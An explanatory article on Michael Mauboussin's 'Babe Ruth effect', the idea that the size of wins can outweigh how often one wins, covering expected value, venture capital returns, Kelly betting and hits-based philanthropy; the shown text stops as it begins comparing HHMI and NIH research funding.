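# The Babe Ruth effect: why the size of wins can matter more than how often you win

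## Mauboussin's argument and where it came from, 2002 to 2007

In bets, investments and other decisions whose results depend partly on chance, someone who is wrong most of the time can still come out ahead if the wins are large enough compared with the losses. Michael Mauboussin, an American investment strategist, named this the Babe Ruth effect, after the baseball player who had struck out more times than any other batter when he retired and was also one of the best hitters the game has had.

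Mauboussin introduces the idea with a story he heard from a fund manager. A company had hired about twenty managers to invest its money, and its treasurer, unhappy with their combined results, decided to weed out the weak ones. The treasurer reasoned that about half of a random selection of stocks would beat the market, and so judged each manager by the share of their stocks that did. One manager scored among the worst, although his portfolio had one of the best returns. The treasurer fired the other low scorers and called him in to explain. He answered that "the frequency of correctness does not matter", only its magnitude does. *Michael Mauboussin* (Hopkins, 2018) reprints the passage.

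Mauboussin names neither the manager nor the company, so the story is an illustration more than evidence, but its arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose a manager puts equal sums into four stocks, of which three fall 5% and the fourth rises 40%. The portfolio gains 6.25% with a hit rate (the share of bets that succeed) of one in four. The example also shows a further problem with the treasurer's method. If those four stocks made up the whole market, a manager who picked one at random would beat the market a quarter of the time, not half. Real stock returns are skewed in the same way over long periods. *Probabilities and Payoffs* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2025) cites the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder's finding that about 60% of stocks around the world returned less than Treasury bills and that roughly 2% of them created about 90% of the wealth. A hit rate somewhat below 50% may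 therefore be no worse than chance.

Mauboussin first set out the argument in a 2002 research note written with Kristen Bartholdson for the investment bank Credit Suisse First Boston. He then made it the third chapter of a book of essays for investors, *More Than You Know*, and called the chapter "The Babe Ruth Effect: Frequency Versus Magnitude in Expected Value". The book came out in 2006, and an updated and expanded edition followed a year later (Mauboussin, 2007). He has taught at Columbia University's business school since 1993, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. He later became head of consilient research at Counterpoint Global, part of Morgan Stanley's investment arm (MOI Global, *Michael Mauboussin on His Book, More Than You Know*).

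### Expected value and the break-even hit rate

Expected value is the sum of all possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For a bet with only two outcomes, let p be the chance of winning, W the gain from a win and L the loss from a failure, written as a positive number. Then:

E = pW − (1 − p)L

The bet breaks even on average when E is zero. Solving for p gives the break-even hit rate:

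p* = L / (W + L)

The break-even rate depends only on the ratio of W to L. Investors call this the slugging ratio, the average gain on winning bets divided by the average loss on losing ones. To break even, a bettor needs to win half the time with a ratio of 1, a third of the time with a ratio of 2, and one time in ten with a ratio of 9. Rewriting the first formula as E = (W + L)(p − p*) shows that a bet has a positive expected value whenever the actual hit rate, p, exceeds the break-even rate, p*, however low both are.

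Mauboussin opens the chapter with a saying he attributes to brokerage offices, that an investor who is right 51% of the time will come out ahead. By the formula, this is true only if the average loss is no more than about 1.04 times the average gain. The bets below, all of which Mauboussin uses, show how far the break-even win rate can be from 51%.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Gain | Loss | Expected value | Break-even hit rate |
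|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The market rises over the next week | 70% | 1% | 10% | −2.3% | 91% |
| A highly priced stock meets its earnings forecast | 75% | 1% | 10% | −1.75% | 91% |
| A $1 option pays off | 10% | $24 | $1 | +$1.50 | 4% |

The market bet comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an options trader who described it in his 2001 book *Fooled by Randomness*. Taleb was betting on a fall even though he thought a small rise was more likely. This was consistent, though his colleagues saw a contradiction, because a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall give an expected return of −2.3%. At those payoffs, he would have needed to be about 91% sure of a rise for buying to be worthwhile. The stock in the second row has the same payoffs, so its expected return is also negative, despite a slightly better chance of success.

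Options illustrate the opposite case, in which an investor loses most of the time but still makes money. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, and it expires worthless if using that right would bring in nothing. In *More Than You Know*, Mauboussin asks the reader to imagine buying ten options for $1 each. Nine expire worthless and the tenth rises to $25, so the buyer makes $15 on the $10 spent, with a hit rate of 10%. Taleb had criticised the investor Jim Rogers for avoiding options on the grounds that 90% of them expire at a loss. Mauboussin agrees with Taleb that Rogers confused how often options pay with how much they pay on average.

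That reply rebuts a bad reason for avoiding options but doesn't give a good reason for buying them. The buyer's profit depends on the tenth option rising to $25, a figure Mauboussin assumed. If it had risen only to $8, the buyer would have lost money with the same hit rate. Mauboussin and Callahan report research showing that investors commonly overpay for stocks that resemble lottery tickets, and some financial economists conclude that it is better to sell such payoffs than to buy them. Taleb disagrees and holds that markets underprice extreme outcomes, a dispute about price that hit rates can't settle.

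The result in the example is also an average over many buyers, and someone who buys only ten options may not get it. If each option has an independent one-in-ten chance of paying off, a buyer of ten will have no winner about 35% of the time, and a buyer of twenty will have none about 12% of the time.

### Whether frequency really "does not matter"

Taken literally, the fund manager's answer is wrong. The formula includes the hit rate p as well as W and L, and each extra percentage point of p adds (W + L)/100 to the average profit. That is two cents for an even-money bet of $1 and 25 cents for the $1 option, because the option pays much more when it succeeds. If an option buyer's true hit rate is 3% instead of 10%, an average profit of $1.50 per option becomes an average loss of 25 cents. So an extra percentage point can matter most in the same bets that people cite to show that frequency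 is unimportant, and a 3% chance is much harder to tell from a 10% chance than the gap in profit would suggest.

Mauboussin has since softened the wording. He and Dan Callahan, a colleague at Counterpoint Global, wrote in 2025 that how often an investor is right "is not all that matters". They also discuss work by Joe Peta, a former Wall Street trader who analysed the records of portfolio managers at a large hedge fund that ran many strategies at once. Peta found that a manager's hit rate, the daily share of their stocks that beat comparable stocks in the same sector, was one of the most important signals of skill, and he argued that a rate above 50% was a key to success. Scott Bessent, a former chief investment officer at the investor George Soros's firm, had said that Soros built his record with a hit rate under 50%, which Peta called "impossible".

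Mauboussin and Callahan accept Peta's measure for the kind of fund he studied but reject the general claim. They point to trend followers, who buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, and can succeed with hit rates below 50%. Both findings are consistent with the formula. When gains and losses are of similar size, the break-even rate is near 50% and the hit rate is a fair summary of skill, but it is a poor one when a few gains are much larger than the typical loss. Venture capital, which loses money on most of its investments, is a more extreme case.

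Ruth's own record does not support the literal slogan either, because he succeeded often as well as hitting for power. His career batting average, the share of official at-bats in which he got a hit, was .342, which is very high. His career on-base percentage, which counts walks as well as hits, was .474. That ranks second in the major leagues, according to the league's article *Josh Gibson's stats, talent transcend even his own legend*. Alpha Architect, an investment firm that has retold the argument on its blog, points to his 714 home runs and to his being the all-time leader in strikeouts when he retired.

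Ruth no longer holds the record that gave the effect its name, the highest career slugging percentage in Major League Baseball. In May 2024 the league added to its records the statistics of more than 2,300 players from the Negro Leagues, in which Black players competed while the major leagues excluded them. Blum (2024), in *Josh Gibson becomes MLB career and season batting leader*, reported that this put the catcher Josh Gibson first, with .718 to Ruth's .690. Mauboussin and Callahan were therefore out of date when they wrote in February 2025 that Ruth's slugging percentage "remains the highest" in the league's history.

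The comparison between Ruth and Gibson is a good test of the slogan. A batter's slugging percentage is the number of bases gained from hits divided by at-bats, with one base for a single and four for a home run. It is in effect an expected value, since it combines how often a player hits with how far the hits take him. (The investors' slugging ratio leaves frequency out, despite the similar name.) Dividing slugging percentage by batting average gives bases per hit, which measures magnitude alone. Ruth averaged about 2.02 bases per hit and Gibson, who batted .372, about 1.93. Gibson has the higher slugging percentage because he got hits more often.

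### Investors, horseplayers and card counters

Mauboussin was interested in how successful people in several fields had arrived at the same arithmetic separately, and he never presented it as a discovery. In the 2002 note, he and Bartholdson drew on Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, the horseplayer Steven Crist, the blackjack theorist Edward Thorp, and Taleb. The same five appear in the endnotes to chapter 3 of the book.

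Buffett gave the plainest version at Berkshire's annual meeting in 1989. He described multiplying the probability of a gain by its size, then subtracting the probability of a loss times its size, which is the two-outcome formula in words. He called the method imperfect but said "that's what it's all about."

Crist, who wrote about betting on horse races, adds the price of a bet, which the baseball comparison lacks. In a passage that Mauboussin quotes, he argues that bettors should look for horses whose odds are better than their actual chances, rather than for the horse most likely to win. Suppose the favourite has a 50% chance of winning and pays a profit of 80 cents per dollar bet, while an outsider has a 20% chance and pays a profit of $6. On average, the bettor loses 10 cents per dollar on the favourite and earns 40 cents on the outsider. The bettor can calculate the break-even hit rate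 from the odds, and it is about 56% for the favourite and 14% for the outsider. The bettor must then judge the horses' chances better than the crowd does.

The hedge fund manager Michael Steinhardt held much the same view of stocks. He looked for what he called variant perception, a well-founded belief that differs meaningfully from the market consensus. Mauboussin quotes Steinhardt alongside Crist in chapter 1 of the book, on judging decisions by their process, but does not cite Steinhardt in the endnotes to chapter 3.

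Thorp worked out how a blackjack player could count cards to tell when the remaining ones favoured the player over the casino. A player who does this still loses many hands, but profits by betting little when the odds are bad and more when they are good, so the player's choices help determine the size of the wins. Thorp used a rule known as the Kelly criterion to work out how much more to bet.

The best-known statement of the idea in finance, usually attributed to Soros, is that being right or wrong matters less than how much money one makes when right and loses when wrong. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed money for Soros, told the interviewer Jack Schwager that this was perhaps the most significant thing he had learned from Soros, and Schwager published the conversation in *The New Market Wizards*. Both Market Folly's *Lessons From Stanley Druckenmiller* (2013) and Business Insider trace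 the remark to that book. The endnotes to Mauboussin's third chapter do not mention Soros.

Beyond the aphorism, Druckenmiller described how a trader can influence both sides of the slugging ratio. He said Soros was the best loss taker he had ever seen, willing to walk away from any trade that did not work, which keeps L small. When Soros had great conviction he bet heavily, which makes W large. Market Folly also quotes Druckenmiller as saying that a trader should first protect capital and grind out a gain of 30 or 40 percent, and only then, with enough conviction, try for 100 percent.

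The fund manager Bill Miller also used baseball to distinguish how often investors win from how much they win, in a 2006 interview that Novel Investor's *The Importance of Slugging Percentage in Investing* reproduces. He credited the baseball manager Earl Weaver with the observation that three-run home runs win more games than sacrifice bunts.

### Why the lesson is hard to follow

Mauboussin attributes the company treasurer's mistake with this simple arithmetic to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this tendency in 1979. In the book, Mauboussin put the effect of a loss at about two and a half times that of an equal gain. By 2025, he and Callahan were using lower figures from a survey of published estimates, with an average of about 2.0 and a median of 1.7.

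The ten options show how loss aversion makes a long shot less attractive. If losing a dollar hurts as much as gaining $2.50 pleases, the felt value of one option is 0.10 × $24 less 0.90 × $2.50, or 15 cents, against a true expected value of $1.50. The effect depends on how often people check their results. A buyer who looked only at the final total for the ten options would see a gain of $15 and no loss. Mauboussin and Callahan estimate from past results that the stock market rises on about 55% of days but in 73% of years, so an investor who looks daily sees far more losses from the same holdings.

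Their most striking evidence is an experiment from 2005. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues gave each participant $20 in play money to exchange later for a gift certificate. In each of 20 rounds, participants could keep $1 or invest it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails returned $2.50. Each dollar invested returned $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to invest every time, which carried only about a 13% chance of ending with less than $20.

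The researchers compared 19 healthy people with 15 patients who had damage in parts of the brain that process emotion, such as the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. They also included 7 control patients with damage elsewhere, to check whether brain damage in general could explain any difference.

| Group | Rounds invested | Invested after a loss | Invested after a win | Average final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
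| Emotion-related damage (15) | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| Healthy participants (19) | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |
| Other brain damage (7) | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |

All three groups invested at a high rate at first. As the game went on, the healthy participants and the control patients invested less often, especially after a loss, while the patients with emotion-related damage kept investing at about the same rate.

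The investment rates are better evidence than the final amounts. Each round invested added 25 cents on average, so at the rates they invested, the patients with emotion-related damage could expect to finish with about $24.19 and the healthy participants with about $22.88. The difference in investment rates therefore explains about $1.30 of the $2.90 gap between these groups, and luck with the coin explains the rest. Bad luck left the control patients about $3 below their expected total. The groups were also small, and the healthy participants invested less than the patients even after winning, which loss aversion does not readily explain.

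The experiment also does not show that people without fear make better investors. Shiv and colleagues chose a game with known odds in the player's favour and stakes that could not ruin anyone. The same patients had done poorly on an earlier gambling task in which they did not know the odds, and the researchers cite previous work in which similar patients kept taking risks until they suffered catastrophic losses. Bets in the coin game also won half the time. Someone who buys options with a one-in-ten chance of success faces far longer runs of failure and is much less certain that the odds are good.

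Mauboussin advises organisations to change how they discuss and judge decisions, since they can hardly change how people feel about losing. He describes a former student, by then a successful hedge fund manager, who was abolishing target prices at his firm. The firm's analysts would instead have to state the possible outcomes for a stock, including the bad ones, with a probability for each. An analyst who has written down a 40% chance of failure is easier to forgive if the failure comes, and has less reason to hunt for evidence that the recommendation was right.

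## Venture capital and the limits set by compounding, 2012 to 2026

Venture capitalists use money from pension funds, universities and other institutions to buy stakes in young companies, most of which disappoint. They can lose only what they put in, while a single success may repay it many times over. Mauboussin's argument therefore suits their business better than it suits ordinary stock picking. Some venture capitalists go further and conclude that an investor who seldom fails is being too cautious.

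Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, made that case from his own results. In *Black Swan Farming*, Graham (2012) reported that the companies Y Combinator had backed were worth about $10 billion in total, and that two of them, Dropbox and Airbnb, accounted for about three quarters of it. This is a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme cases make up much of the total. Graham concluded that a startup's chance of becoming enormous matters to an investor's returns, while its chance of succeeding at all hardly does. A few 19-year-olds with no settled plan might have a better chance of becoming enormous than a safer team.

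Graham also estimated what share of each batch should be able to raise significant funding from the investors who came to see it. He thought Y Combinator could take ten times as much risk as those investors, and that its help might triple a startup's expected value. On those figures, the share should be only about 30%. The one time he had calculated the actual rate, it was 94%. He admitted that he could never bring himself to aim for 30%. Both inputs were guesses, though, and he assumed that reward would rise in proportion to risk.

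### The Horsley Bridge data

Better evidence came three years later from Chris Dixon of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, who also adopted Mauboussin's name for the idea. Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, had given him anonymous data on the hundreds of funds it had backed since 1985. *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) reports that about 6% of the investments, representing 4.5% of the money, produced about 60% of the returns. If "returns" here means the money paid back, each dollar in the other 94% of investments returned about 0.4 times as much as the average dollar. Those investments therefore lost money as a group unless the whole portfolio returned more than about 2.4 times its cost.

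Dixon then compared funds by their overall performance. He defined a home run as an investment that returned more than ten times its cost. Successful funds had more home runs and bigger ones, which returned about 20 times their cost in good funds and almost 70 times in great funds. The share of investments that lost money was high in bad funds and lower in good funds, but rose again in great ones. Dixon took this as proof of the Babe Ruth effect, with the best funds taking big risks that lead to either big wins or big losses.

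His firm has an interest in that conclusion, since it raises money from people who must tolerate many failures. The data also cover only funds that one investor chose to back. Andrew Chen, another technology investor, describes a milder pattern, in which funds that returned more than five times their money had losing investments about as often as funds that returned two to three times.

A larger problem is that Dixon sorted the funds by their returns. Suppose half of all funds took wild risks, the other half took moderate ones, and both groups earned the same on average. The wild funds would end up at the two extremes, some with a huge winner and some with none, and the moderate funds would fill the middle. Loss rates would then be high at both ends, as in Dixon's chart, even though the wild funds did no better on average.

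### How often stocks, buyouts and startups lose money

Mauboussin and Callahan compare venture capital with holding large US stocks for five years and with buyouts, in which a fund buys control of an established company. The last column below shows the slugging ratio needed to break even at each hit rate p, which is (1 − p)/p.

| Investment | Returns observed | Lost money | Most common outcome | Break-even slugging ratio |
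|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US stocks, 1985–2024 | about 34,000 | 25% | gain of up to 50% | 0.33 |
| Buyout deals, mostly mid-1990s to 2018 | over 15,000 | 27% | loss of 50–100% | 0.37 |
| Venture deals, mostly mid-1990s to 2018 | over 31,000 | 62% | loss of 50–100% | 1.63 |

Buyouts lose money about as often as stocks do, but their most common result is far worse, a difference that the hit rate alone doesn't show. In venture capital, the average winner has to gain 1.63 times what the average loser loses for investors to break even. The samples are not quite alike, because the private deals are global and the stocks are those of large American companies. The five-year periods for stocks also overlap, so the 34,000 observations provide less evidence than 34,000 independent ones would.

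Mauboussin and Callahan use the hit rate and the slugging ratio together to describe the form an investor's skill takes. Venture funds combine a low hit rate with a high slugging ratio, while funds that trade stocks by computer model do the reverse, and either approach can work.

Breaking even is also a low standard for money that could have gone into the stock market. Researchers therefore divide a private fund's return by what the same money would have earned in public stocks. By that measure, venture capital has beaten the market over time, and by more than buyouts have. But Mauboussin and Callahan add that its gains came in bursts, between long stretches when it did about as well as the market or worse. Returns also varied very widely between funds, and the worst funds did much worse than public stocks.

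### Why some venture firms keep winning

Research on why the same venture capital firms keep succeeding suggests that other firms can't easily match them just by accepting more failures in pursuit of bigger wins. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) studied US venture investments made from 1961 to 2008 and followed their outcomes until 2016. They counted an investment as a success if the company later sold shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO), and in a second set of tests they also counted acquisitions. About one investment in five led to an IPO.

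Each additional IPO among a firm's first ten investments predicted an IPO rate about 1.6 percentage points higher on its later investments, or 8% above the average. Comparing only investments made in the same year, state, industry and stage of company growth removed roughly half of this advantage. The rest faded as firms made more investments, and little was left after the 60th.

To find out whether talent explained a firm's early wins, Nanda and colleagues looked at how other investors had done in the niches where the firm made its first ten investments. Those results cannot reflect the firm's own skill at choosing or coaching companies, but they predicted its later success about as well as its own early record did. This suggests that the firm had mostly benefited from investing in good niches at a good time. Firms with a strong start did no better than others when they moved into new niches,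 so a talent for spotting good niches did not explain the early wins either.

Early success did change how firms invested. They joined larger groups of investors, became better connected and focused less on startups' first funding rounds, when prospects are hardest to judge. These changes accounted for 57% to 74% of the advantage that remained within niches. The researchers argue that entrepreneurs and other investors take early success as a sign of quality and offer the lucky firm better deals. They quote Dixon, who put venture success at about 10% picking companies and 90% finding the right deals and being the firm that entrepreneurs choose.

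The study counts an IPO the same whether it returns three times the investment or seventy, so it explains persistent hit rates but can't show who gets the biggest wins. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) come closer in *Human Capital in Venture Capital* by estimating profits in dollars. They used archived company websites and commercial databases to trace the careers of more than 100,000 people at US venture firms between 1996 and 2025. They had enough detail to estimate lifetime profits for about 12,000 investors. The top 1%, about 120 people, made 57% of the roughly $1.2 trillion total, and the top 5% made 90%.

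A few investors would earn most of the profits even if everyone chose at random, because a few companies create most of the value. Repeated success is therefore better evidence of real differences between investors than concentrated profits are. Jackson and Strebulaev counted a deal as successful if the company went public, reached a valuation of $1 billion or sold for at least five times the capital it had raised. Investors with five or more earlier successes had a success rate 6.7 percentage points higher than those with none, a gap equal to nearly half the average rate. Jackson and Strebulaev see this as a strong sign of individual skill, though they can't separate skill at choosing good companies from skill at helping them afterwards.

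They also tested whether fame brings better deals, using the Midas List, *Forbes*'s annual ranking of 100 top venture investors. They reconstructed the ranking from public data, then compared people who made the list unexpectedly with people who unexpectedly missed it. Those who made it became 5.5 percentage points more likely to make an investment in a given year that later succeeded, an increase of about 10%. Their existing investments did not improve, so access to new deals is a more likely explanation than better help for companies. The evidence is weaker in the closest comparison, between the last five people on the list and the five who seemed to have just missed it. The effect on overall success was practically zero in that comparison, although those on the list did invest more often in companies that later reached $5 billion. *Forbes* also collects information from the firms themselves,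 so people who made the list unexpectedly may have had better recent deals than public data showed.

The two studies disagree about how much skill matters, but in both, the investors who keep winning succeed more often than their rivals. Neither study compares bold firms with cautious ones, so Dixon could still be right about the best funds. But a new firm that copies those funds' failure rate will not get the same offers from entrepreneurs.

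### When winnings go into the next bet

A venture fund can survive many failures partly because it makes its bets side by side. Funds commonly hold between 10 and 50 companies. If each company has an independent 6% chance of being a big winner like those in Dixon's data, a fund with 10 companies will have no big winner 54% of the time, and a fund with 50 only about 5% of the time. Someone who bets the whole sum in one round after another lacks this protection, because each result multiplies the one before.

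Mauboussin and Callahan illustrate the difference with wheels of fortune from *Fortune's Formula*, a 2005 book by William Poundstone. For every dollar staked, wheel A returns $1 or $2 with equal chance, and wheel C returns 50 cents or $3. The ordinary (arithmetic) average is $1.50 for A and $1.75 for C, so C is better for someone who stakes the same dollar amount each time. A player who reinvests everything should look at the geometric mean, the average growth factor per round. For two equally likely results it is the square root of their product:

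A: √(1 × 2) ≈ 1.41

C: √(0.5 × 3) ≈ 1.22

After 52 weekly spins, half of them lucky, $1 becomes about $67 million on wheel A and about $38,000 on wheel C.

C still has the higher expected value over the whole year. The average final sum is about $1.4 billion for A and about $4.3 trillion for C, but a few extremely lucky players account for most of C's average. To beat the typical result on A, a player on C needs at least 31 lucky spins out of 52, which happens only about one time in ten.

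Poundstone's third wheel, B, has an arithmetic average of $1.67 but a one-in-six chance of returning nothing. Its geometric mean is therefore zero, and anyone who keeps reinvesting everything will eventually lose it all. Startups often return nothing too, so an investor who put everything into one startup at a time would face the same risk.

### How much to stake

The remedy is to bet only part of one's money. The Kelly criterion, which Thorp used at blackjack, gives the share that makes money grow fastest over many rounds. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money. A player who stakes a fraction f on heads multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f after a win and 1 − f after a loss, so the average growth factor is:

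G = (1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

Growth is greatest when f is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%. For any bet that loses the whole stake if it fails, the best f is the expected profit per dollar divided by the profit per dollar if the bet wins. The table applies the growth formula to a player who starts with $25.

| Share staked on each flip | Average gain per flip | Typical growth per flip | Typical sum after 100 flips |
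|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $113 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $187 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $20 |
| 60% | 12% | −8.1% | less than 1 cent |

The expected gain keeps rising with the stake, but a typical player who bets more than about 39% of their money on each toss loses money over time, even though the coin favours them. Betting half the Kelly stake reduces growth by only about a quarter. Many practitioners bet less than the full Kelly stake because it can bring very large losses along the way, as *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018) warns.

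Long shots call for much smaller stakes. The $1 option that gains $24 one time in ten has an expected profit of 150%, yet the Kelly stake is only 6.25% of the bankroll. If the true chance is 5%, the option still earns 25 cents on the dollar on average, but the right stake falls to about 1%. A buyer who keeps staking 6.25% will typically lose about 1.5% of the bankroll per round. Overestimating a small chance can therefore ruin someone even if their bets are profitable on average.

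People find it hard to judge how much to bet even when they know the odds. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The researchers told them the coin would land heads 60% of the time and that they could keep their winnings, up to a limit that turned out to be $250. In the researchers' simulations, players who steadily bet between 10% and 20% of their money on heads had about a 95% chance of reaching the limit.

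Only 21% of the players did so, and 28% went bust, which the researchers defined as finishing with less than $2. Their average stake was 15%, which is quite sensible, but they varied it wildly, and 18 of them bet everything on a single flip. Two thirds bet on tails at least once. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion. The average payout was $91. (Mauboussin and Callahan give $75, which is the average only for players who neither went bust nor reached the limit.)

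Some of the large bets may have been less foolish than they look. Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, pointed out that Kelly's rule treats the bankroll as all the money a player has. He calculated that the best first bet for someone with $25,000 elsewhere and 25 flips to play is about 66% of the $25. This doesn't justify betting on tails, and the argument is weaker for a game that allowed about 300 flips, because a player who goes bust early gives up hundreds of favourable bets.

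Kelly saw that his rule was not best for everyone. *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024) quotes his remark that if the game stops at a fixed time, the right strategy depends on how the gambler feels about "being broke or possessing a fortune". Someone who can easily afford the loss may reasonably prefer wheel C.

### Paying too much for a long shot

All these calculations take the price of the bet as given, but other buyers may already have pushed up the price of lottery-like stocks. Bali, Cakici and Whitelaw (2011), in *Maxing Out*, ranked stocks by their biggest one-day gain over the previous month, as a rough measure of how much each resembled a lottery ticket. The tenth of stocks with the biggest gains later returned over 1 percentage point less per month than the tenth with the smallest.

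*Trust and Lottery-Related Anomalies* (2026) reports a similar gap, with average returns of 0.25% a month (about 3% a year) for the most lottery-like stocks and 1.28% a month (about 16% a year) for the least. One explanation is that people give too much weight to small chances of a large gain and so overpay for them. But stocks that jump typically belong to small, unprofitable companies, and the gap is no longer statistically significant once the researchers allow for profitability. Investors may be overpaying for weak companies in general, with the lottery-like payoff only part of the attraction.

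Startups don't trade on an open market, and the price can depend on who is buying. Nanda and colleagues cite research showing that entrepreneurs accept lower valuations from more prestigious venture firms, so a famous firm may pay less than an unknown one for a stake in the same risky startup. The institutions that supply the money may not benefit from this discount. Jackson and Strebulaev found that the backgrounds and track records of a fund's team predicted how many successful companies it backed, but not what its investors earned after fees. They suggest that the most successful venture capitalists may keep the extra gains by charging more, though the available data on fund returns may also be too poor to show a link.

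## Hits-based giving, 2016 to 2026

A charitable foundation, like a venture fund, divides a fixed sum among projects that may fail, but it doesn't need to earn its money back. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2016 essay that foundations are therefore even better placed than venture funds to back long shots. He used the term "hits-based giving" for philanthropy that accepts many failed grants in the hope that a few very large successes outweigh them. Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough.

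Karnofsky pointed readers to Graham's essay on Y Combinator for similar ideas about investing. He reached the same conclusion as Mauboussin but did not cite him.

### The 2016 case

Karnofsky compared two imaginary $1 million grants. The first was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The second had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, and he considered them equally promising.

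The break-even hit rate for the second grant is therefore 10%. As with Mauboussin's $1 option, a small error in the odds matters a lot. If the true chance of success is only 5%, the grant prevents 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe grant.

Karnofsky expected most of the best grants to be risky, though he had no preference for risk itself. Foundations can wait decades for results and don't have to justify themselves to voters or shareholders, so they can support ideas that governments and companies will not. He also thought history showed how large the hits could be. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for farming research that led to the Green Revolution, which is often credited with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent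 years building a legal movement with no way of predicting its success. Karnofsky chose these examples for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

He then listed principles he thought sensible elsewhere but wrong for this kind of giving. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence or a high chance of success, defer to experts, avoid controversy, or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He reasoned that each of these rules would have excluded the biggest hits. Strong evidence, for example, usually exists only after someone else has funded an idea thoroughly.

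The most contentious item concerned conflicts of interest. Karnofsky belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and lived with friends who shared that interest. He said the foundation would disclose such ties to its decision-makers and look for opposing views, but would not bar friends from giving advice or seeking money, because a few excellent projects might account for most of its impact. But a funder with little hard evidence depends heavily on personal judgement, which friendship can distort.

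The comparison with venture capital is also weaker than it looks. A venture fund eventually learns what each company was worth, but a foundation may never find out what a grant achieved. A bad grant can also do harm well beyond its cost, whereas a fund can lose no more than it invested. Karnofsky partly allowed for this risk by asking staff to consider a project's worst plausible outcome as well as its best.

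### What the funder says now

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its *Hits-Based Giving*, a shorter page based on the 2016 essay, keeps the two $1 million grants and the comparison with venture capital but is more cautious. The organisation now expects some grants to have no impact, many to perform about as well as it forecast, and a few to produce a disproportionate share of the good it does.

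It also suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and notes that failed bets can have real costs. It treats this uncertainty as "a practical reason to favor lower-risk opportunities", even when a riskier grant looks better on paper. In 2016, Karnofsky was more concerned that the foundation would miss hits by being too careful.

Coefficient Giving has made other, similar changes. It still doesn't insist on strong evidence, but it won't fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. It looks for people with strong track records and says one of its most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results. Staff forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and check those forecasts later.

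The organisation lists three of its own bets that paid off:

- **Protein design.** From 2017 it funded David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had struggled to attract steady funding for its plan to use machine learning. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
- **Housing.** It was the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for looser planning rules and has since won reforms in California and New York City.
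- **Farm animals.** From 2016 it paid for campaigns against the worst forms of confinement. More than 2,700 companies have pledged to stop using eggs from caged hens, and Coefficient Giving estimates that the campaigns improve the lives of over 250 million birds a year.

It also names disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population and might be used against mosquitoes that carry malaria, have advanced the science but not yet saved any lives. After COVID-19 it supported campaigns for spending on pandemic preparedness, but governments never authorised most of the money. Many of its science grants produced completed research that did little for the field.

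These lists can't show whether the approach works, because they don't compare the value of the hits with the cost of everything else. Baker was already a leading scientist before the first grant, as Coefficient Giving acknowledges, so he would probably have had some of his later success without it.

### Counting the hits

The historical examples have the same weakness. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that they might reflect survivorship bias, since people remember the Green Revolution and forget the failures. But he argued that he had not searched a huge field to find them, because the donors involved would have been on any short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their subjects. That makes the examples less likely to be flukes, but it doesn't show how much the other donors on those lists spent or what their giving achieved.

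A deeper complaint is that hits-based giving seems impossible to disprove, because its supporters expect most grants to fail. In 2016, Peter Wildeford, an effective altruist then known as Peter Hurford, proposed a test in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* He suggested taking the ten largest foundations of 1975 to 2000, adding up the good done by their biggest hits, and dividing it by everything they had spent. A result about as good as giving cash directly to poor people would largely convince him. He worried that a funder who chose badly would in effect pick projects at random and get average results, which might be worse than those of proven work against malaria.

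Wildeford offered $1,500 to anyone who could answer the question, and later raised this to $2,000 for a more detailed plan. A volunteer would pick 40 grants from ten organisations, five inclined to take risks and five inclined to follow evidence. Wildeford and a colleague would then judge the grants without knowing who had made them. In August 2017 he reported that the study of the ten largest foundations was not feasible. Most had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000.

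Forecasts allow a partial test without such records. If a funder gives each of its grants a 10% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the first 44 will all fail is only 1%. A run that long would be good evidence that the forecasts were too high. If each grant had a 1% chance, equally strong evidence would take 459 failures in a row, which is more grants than many foundations could afford. Even if the forecasts of success were accurate, the hits might not be large enough to make up for the failures.

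### Does tolerating failure produce better research?

The best evidence comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, supports scientists for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) has traditionally funded specific projects, with shorter review cycles and less tolerance for disappointing results.

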